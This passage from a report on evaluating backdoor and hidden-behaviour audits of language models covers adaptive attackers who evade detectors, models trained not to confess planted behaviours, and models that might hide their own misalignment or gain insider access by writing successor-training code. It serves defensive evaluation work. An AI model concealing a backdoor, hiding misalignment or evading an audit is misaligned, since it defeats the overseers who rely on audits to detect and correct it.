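| Knows the audit | Groundedness Drift | 10% | 69.3% to 92.4% |
| Knows the audit | Unsupported Groundedness | 10% | 46.2% to 63.3% |
| Knows the audit | Groundedness Drift | 20% | 46.1% to 85.6% |
| Knows the audit | Unsupported Groundedness | 20% | 43.4% to 50.6% |

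Groundedness Drift did far worse against the prepared attacker even though it was allowed twice as many false alarms. For three of the four families, its AUROC fell below 0.5, so it tended to rank clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones. The second method recovered some of the loss using up to 12 queries per input, but Liu and Zou conclude that it does not close the gap and is suitable only for choosing cases for human review.

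They describe the main results only as a measure of how well the audit works against attackers who haven't prepared for it. Without the second test, a reader could easily have mistaken a detection rate above 90% for a security guarantee. The prepared attacker still attacks through training examples, so the result is a problem for fine-tuning companies as well as for people who download weights.

### What to report with an error rate

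An evaluator should state which attacker an error rate applies to, including what that attacker could change and what it knew about the audit. If there was an adaptive test, the evaluator should also state how much effort went into it.

The evaluator should then describe the model population: the base models, the methods used to plant the behaviour, and how many of the test models are independent. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), for example, reports a detector that flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates are about 77% to 98% and 2% to 26%. But the edited checkpoints are all variants of three base models, so they are weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on a fourth base model than 35 independent models would be.

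Testing an audit on clean models is as important as testing it on compromised ones. Arazzi and Nocera's two tests for image classifiers flagged the same class in 69.7% of backdoored models, but also in 12 of 48 clean ones (25%). Agreement between the tests therefore multiplies the odds of a backdoor by only about 2.8. Controls also showed that random tokens could set off some of the models in *ToxScreen*, and that introspection adapters often report behaviours that a model doesn't have.

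The controls should include clean models trained in different ways. When Khilar tried the weight comparison on six clean models with a different training recipe, it flagged two. After a correction for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none, but zero out of six is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 46%.

An audit report also needs to state the threshold and what happens to cases the audit doesn't decide. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested scanners that look for malicious code in model files. One of them, ModelScan, gave a definite verdict on only 67 of 135 labelled groups of files (49.6%), and all 67 verdicts were right. The counts imply that it caught 22 of 70 malicious groups, or 31%. *Lazare, veni foras* had a similar problem with AI agents that could answer "undetermined". GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on 99% of the clean checkpoints. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly passed 96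 of 103 clean checkpoints, but also passed 47 of 114 edited ones. Which agent is more useful depends on what the recipient does with an undecided checkpoint, and a single accuracy figure would hide this.

Finally, the evaluator should say whether they fixed the threshold before seeing the test results. Suppose an evaluator tests a score that is pure noise on five bad files and 17 clean ones. There is a 23% chance that a bad file gets the highest score, and the evaluator could then set the threshold just below that score and report a detection with no false alarms. An evaluator who tried ten such scores would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that allowed this.

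Even careful papers can be unclear about how they set thresholds. Liu and Zou say in their main text that their own thresholds came from the 256 clean examples and that they chose thresholds afterwards only for the competing methods. But in an appendix they say that they chose the threshold for every detector in the main comparison afterwards, from clean test scores. The difference is probably small, since neither procedure uses the triggered inputs. In the adaptive test, they chose the 10% and 20% thresholds afterwards, but they also report results for Unsupported Groundedness with a threshold set beforehand. With that threshold, between 57.7% and 72.3% of attacks got through, with false-positive rates of 4.0% to 7.8%.

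## Whether papers state their access assumptions, and how to state them

An error rate applies only to the attacker the testers assumed, so readers need to know who that was. The critics of introspection adapters claim that auditing papers rarely state who controls the weights, when, and with what capabilities. Their examples are the adapters, general-purpose probes, and Safe LoRA, a method that checks whether fine-tuning has moved a model's weights away from directions associated with safe behaviour. These examples illustrate the problem, but the critics did not count how many other papers have it.

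### Seven papers from 2026

The table applies the critics' questions to seven papers. The first two are about alignment auditing, the search for hidden behaviour whatever its origin. The other five are about backdoors or poisoned training data. Where a paper has a threat model, "no statement" means the threat model does not answer the question.

| Paper | Threat-model section? | What the attacker can change | When | Does the attacker know the audit? | What the auditor trusts |
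|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenoy and colleagues | No | No general statement. One experiment simulates an attack through training data. | During fine-tuning, in that experiment | No statement | By implication, that the suspect model comes from the adapter's own base model |
| *AuditBench* | No | No statement | No statement | No statement | By implication, that tools built for the original Llama work on fine-tuned copies |
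| Hughes and colleagues | Yes, a short one | Training data. In one side experiment, the training procedure too. | During fine-tuning | No statement | Its own knowledge of which behaviour to look for |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | Yes | A small number of added training examples | During fine-tuning | No statement, but the paper tests 12 models with adaptive attacks | The base model, and a task list that includes the poisoned task |
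| Liu and Zou | Yes | Training data, and possibly the training procedure | During fine-tuning | No in the main test, yes in a separate one | 256 clean examples |
| Hasan and Hossain | Yes | Everything, as the model's publisher | Before release | No statement | Its own ability to recognise malicious output |
| *SilentCall* | Yes | Data, training procedure and rewards | Before release | No statement | Depends on the test. The weight comparison needs a clean base model and the publisher's recipe. |

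All five papers on backdoors and poisoning include a threat model, and neither alignment-auditing paper does. The critics' claim is too broad for this sample, although it is right about the paper they criticised. The difference is unsurprising, since a paper about backdoors can hardly avoid describing whoever plants them, while a paper about hidden behaviour in general need not describe an attacker.

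These seven papers are a small sample and were not chosen at random. Even if they had been, five out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 48% to 100%, and zero out of two with anything from 0% to 84%, and those ranges overlap. The two alignment-auditing papers also share three authors and both involve the Anthropic Fellows programme, so the missing sections may reflect the habits of one group of researchers.

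### What the alignment-auditing papers leave open

Shenoy and colleagues begin with developers or users whose fine-tuning gives a model behaviour that is unexpected, deliberately harmful or hard to detect. Both the fine-tuning company's customer and EvilCorp fit that description.

The paper on introspection adapters comes closest to stating a threat model in its description of the cipher experiment. Its discussion of limitations covers false alarms, the choice of behaviours for calibration and the resources needed to build the tool, but not who may write to the weights. The abstract describes introspection adapters as "practically useful" for auditing fine-tuned models. The clinic has a fine-tuned model, so it could reasonably conclude that the tool was meant for cases like its own.

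*AuditBench* mostly treats the model itself as the adversary. The researchers trained their models not to confess so that their results would carry over to more capable models that might hide their own misalignment. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery or cheating on programming tests, could plausibly arise by accident, but a secret preference for Russia's interests would more likely be trained in deliberately. The benchmark scores both kinds of behaviour in the same way, which is fine for comparing tools but leaves unclear what a score means when there is a human attacker.

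One of the paper's tools also relies on an assumption about the weights. The company Goodfire built the sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers applied them to their own fine-tuned copies of that model. This was safe because they had done the fine-tuning themselves. An auditor examining a vendor's model lacks that assurance, and the paper could have said so.

### Threat models that still leave doubt

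A paper can include a threat-model section and still leave its assumptions unclear. Hughes and colleagues describe the defender's access precisely, and explain that an auditor might not have the training data because attackers may have deleted it or because an open-source model may have come without it. They then say that their assumptions are consistent with data poisoning.

Their two reasons suggest more powerful attackers than that. Someone who can delete a laboratory's training data has inside access and may also be able to reach the weights. The publisher of an open-source model certainly could have changed its weights. The main experiments use models poisoned through their data, so the results are evidence about data-poisoning attackers, even though the stated motivation would also cover the clinic.

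In a side experiment, the same researchers changed the training procedure to make backdoors harder for certain detectors to find, which only someone who runs the training could do. They report how well the backdoors worked and how much the change damaged the models, but not whether their own trigger searches still succeeded. The experiment therefore shouldn't count as an adaptive test of those searches.

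Liu and Zou write that the attacker "poisons the victim during fine-tuning", which could mean that the attacker slips examples into another party's dataset or runs the fine-tuning. Their introduction mentions both malicious instructions in training data and fine-tuning by third parties. A customer of a fine-tuning service might be able to carry out the attack, since it works through poisoned examples. The provider would want to know whether the attacker also needed to choose the training settings.

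*SilentCall* and *Localize-and-Detect* are much clearer. *SilentCall* states in one sentence that the attacker trains and publishes the model, and adds that the attacker does not control the user's computer, prompts or monitoring. *Localize-and-Detect* lists what the attacker cannot do: change the base model's weights, alter the training algorithm, see the system prompts in use, or control the order of the training examples. A fine-tuning provider could check each item on that list against its own service.

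*Localize-and-Detect* also goes beyond its threat model in one experiment. It tests its first stage, which locates the affected subject, on eight models from Concept-ROT, an attack that edits weights directly, and the stage located the poisoned concepts. This is useful extra evidence, but eight models made by one known method don't justify extending the paper's claim to weight-tampering attackers in general, so the paper is right to keep its threat model narrower than its experiments.

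#### What the attacker knows

Papers omit the attacker's knowledge of the audit more often than any other item. Of the five threat models, only Liu and Zou's covers it.

The omission matters most where the attacker has the most control. Hasan and Hossain assume an attacker who fine-tunes and publishes the model, and who can therefore choose how much of the training data to poison. In their test models, backdoor examples made up 80% of that data. They conclude that feeding a model's answers back to it works largely because the model starts to write the kind of user message it saw most often in training, and most of those messages were triggers. They say that realistic attacks use 1% to 3% and that their method is untested at those rates. So they identify the attacker correctly, but their experiment also depends on a poisoning rate that this attacker could change.

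#### The auditor gets more attention than the attacker

The papers tend to describe the auditor's access in more detail than the attacker's. Hasan and Hossain compare their method with six others by whether each works with black-box access, without a reference model, and without knowledge of the trigger. *SilentCall* sorts its tests by what a defender needs, which ranges from the commands an agent issues to the recipe for training a harmless copy.

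Such comparisons help the clinic work out which tests it could run, but not which would succeed against EvilCorp. A method that needs very little from the auditor may still work only if the attacker has been very careless.

### What larger surveys have counted

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. They found that more than half had, at least partly, an "inappropriate threat model", by which they chiefly mean that a paper overlooks attacks on the learning system itself, such as poisoning.

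That figure is cause for concern about security research, which has a long tradition of writing threat models, but it isn't evidence for or against the critics' claim, because a paper can have a threat-model section that Arp and colleagues would judge inappropriate. Their sample also consists largely of papers that use machine learning for security tasks such as detecting malware, and it predates the audits discussed here.

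In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared the assumptions behind the six most-studied attacks with answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. Every threat model applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had access to information they would rarely have in practice.

This usefully corrects the critics' argument, because an auditor can also err by assuming too strong an attacker. If a fine-tuning company rejected every tool that fails against tampered weights, it would lose some that could catch customers submitting poisoned data. Neither survey counts how often papers on auditing language models say who controls the weights, so how common the omission is in this field remains unknown.

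### The case for leaving the attacker out

The best reason to omit an attacker is that there may not be one. A company that trains its own model may worry that the model has learned to flatter users or cheat on programming tests because training happened to reward this. Nobody planted the behaviour or is trying to hide it from the auditor. Adding an attacker to the threat model would serve no purpose here, and a tool that failed against such an attacker might still be excellent at finding behaviour the model learned by accident.

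A related argument is that researchers who build a general tool can't foresee all its uses. An introspection adapter could serve a developer, a fine-tuning provider or a model hub, each with different opponents. The people who deploy the tool know their own circumstances, so perhaps they should write the threat model. Committing to one scenario may also be risky because, according to *AuditBench*, nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models. The paper recommends testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

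These are good reasons not to demand that every tool withstand every attacker, but weaker reasons to leave access assumptions unstated, because an audit for accidents has them too. It depends on nobody having altered the weights between training and audit, and usually on the suspect model resembling the ones on which researchers calibrated the tool. Researchers can say so in one sentence: "We designed this method to find behaviour that arose by accident, and we have not tested it against anyone who is trying to hide something." That sentence is easy to add and would stop the clinic from relying on the tool for the wrong purpose.

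Researchers can leave the threat model to users only if users know what the tool depends on. The clinic can describe EvilCorp better than any researcher, but it can't be expected to know that a sparse autoencoder built for one set of weights may give misleading results on another. Researchers can state that limitation without predicting who will use the tool.

The argument from accidents also stops applying once a paper claims to detect attacks. Shenoy and colleagues could have presented their work only as a way to find unintended behaviour, but they also present it as a way to detect attacks through a fine-tuning service, so readers can reasonably ask what the attackers can change.

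Models that might hide their own misalignment are a harder case. No outsider has tampered with the weights, but the model itself may work against the auditor. The questions about a human attacker mostly still apply: whether the model could have learned about the audit from its training data, whether it can tell when an audit is under way, and whether it can influence only its answers or also writes code for the system that trains its successor. A model that writes such code might have an insider's access, and the audit would need to treat it as an insider.

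### A short template

The critics propose that every auditing paper state when the adversary can act, what it can touch, and what it knows. Under the second item, they also ask what the auditor treats as a faithful reference. On timing, they advise researchers who calibrate a method on one checkpoint and run it on another to name the period in between during which they trust that nobody interfered.

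Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave similar advice for image classifiers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They describe a threat model in terms of the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and ask researchers to make specific claims that others can test. The attacker's goal is missing from the critics' three questions, and an audit needs it, because a search for hateful output may tell the clinic nothing about drug promotion. Combining the two gives six short questions:

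1. **Goal:** What does the attacker want the model to do, and what must it still do normally?
2. **Access:** What can the attacker change, and how much of it?
3. **Timing:** Between which steps can they change it?
4. **Knowledge:** What do they know about the audit, and can they try again after failing?
5. **Trust:** What does the auditor assume is sound, and why?
6. **Limits:** Which attackers and behaviours does the claim leave out?

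The answers determine what a reported error rate means. In the earlier notation, $H$ is the set of harmful models, $R$ the set the attacker could produce, and $A(w, I)$ the audit. A measured claim has the form

$$\Pr_{w \sim Q}[A(w,I)=\text{flag}] \ge t, \qquad \Pr_{w \sim Q_0}[A(w,I)=\text{flag}] \le f,$$

where $Q$ describes how the testers picked harmful models from $R \cap H$, $Q_0$ describes how they picked clean ones, $t$ is the claimed detection rate and $f$ the claimed limit on false alarms. The goal defines $H$, access and timing define $R$, and trust defines $I$. Knowledge determines whether the attacker can look at $A$ before choosing $w$, and so whether $Q$ resembles the attacker's choice. The word "robust" on its own specifies none of these.

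#### The two cases, filled in

| Question | Fine-tuning provider | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A customer wants a model that answers harmful requests or has some other hidden behaviour, but passes the provider's ordinary checks. | EvilCorp wants a model that steers patients toward symptoms its drugs treat, but otherwise handles intake well. |
| Access | The customer writes all the examples in their own job, up to the upload limit. They cannot change the base model, the training code or the saved weights. | EvilCorp can change every weight, the files that come with them, and its own account of the training. |
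| Timing | Before training begins. The provider assumes that nobody alters the result between training, audit and use, and compares hashes to check. | At any time before the clinic receives the file. The clinic records the hash on arrival and runs only that file. |
| Knowledge | The customer has read everything published about the audit. They may submit several jobs and learn from which ones the provider rejects. | EvilCorp has read everything published about the audit, and may have run the same tests on its model before delivery. |
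| Trust | The base model, the training system, the stored examples, and calibration models trained in the same way. | Meta's original Llama, the clinic's own computers, and test conversations written by its own staff. |
| Limits | Poison already in the base model, employees who can write to the weights, and customers who upload adapters trained elsewhere. | Poison in Meta's training data, and harmful behaviour unrelated to the vendor's drugs. |

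Completing the form can expose a problem before anyone runs a test. The provider may discover that it accepts uploaded adapters after all, in which case its answer about access is wrong. Or it may notice that rejected customers can simply try again. If an audit catches a certain kind of attack 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer with ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one past it:

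$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because an audit that recognises one version of an attack will often recognise the next. A customer could also do better than chance by learning from each rejection. Either way, the provider should limit repeated attempts, but it would not learn this from a detection rate measured on single jobs.

The entry about trust matters most for the clinic. The clinic wrote on its form that EvilCorp chose the weights, so its list of what it trusts cannot include the assumption that those weights resemble the models used to calibrate a tool.

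### Rewriting a vague claim

If a product description says that an audit is "robust to malicious fine-tuning", a buyer could misunderstand the claim without realizing it. The ph​rase could mean that a model keeps its safeguards when somebody fine-tunes it after release, which is a claim about the model rather than the audit. It could also mean that the audit catches harmful training data from a customer, or that it catches a vendor who did the fine-tuning privately and delivered the finished weights.

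Here is a version of the claim that the cipher experiment by Shenoy and colleagues could support:

> The attacker is a customer who supplies training examples to a company that runs the fine-tuning. The customer has not prepared for this audit, and the company trusts its base model and training system. In 26 of 45 runs on nine models trained to answer encoded harmful requests, one of the audit's five guesses named the behaviour. The experiment included no harmless customers, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate. The claim does not cover attackers who can edit the weights directly.

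This statement is far less impressive than "robust", but a provider can act on it. It shows that the audit missed the behaviour in many runs and that the provider should measure false alarms before accusing anyone. The clinic can tell from the last sentence that it needs something else.

The same treatment helps with a paper that already has a threat model. Hasan and Hossain offer their method as a first line of defence for anyone who downloads a model from a public repository. A fuller statement would be:

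> The attacker fine-tunes and publishes a model without preparing for this test. The test exposed five of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and raised a false alarm on one of six clean models. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the backdoors printed recognisable malicious text. The claim does not cover lower poisoning rates or subtler behaviour.

Rewriting the claim also puts the detection and false-alarm rates on the same scale. The paper reports its detection rate per model (83.3%), but when it compares its false alarms with another method's, it counts them per query, which gives it a rate of only 0.17%. Someone deciding whether to use a downloaded model needs both rates per model. One false alarm among six clean models is about 17%, although six models are too few to establish a rate. Hasan and Hossain note that stopping after four steps instead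 of ten would have removed the false alarm without losing any of the five detections. Because they found this in the same data, someone would have to confirm it on new models before putting the better figure in the claim.
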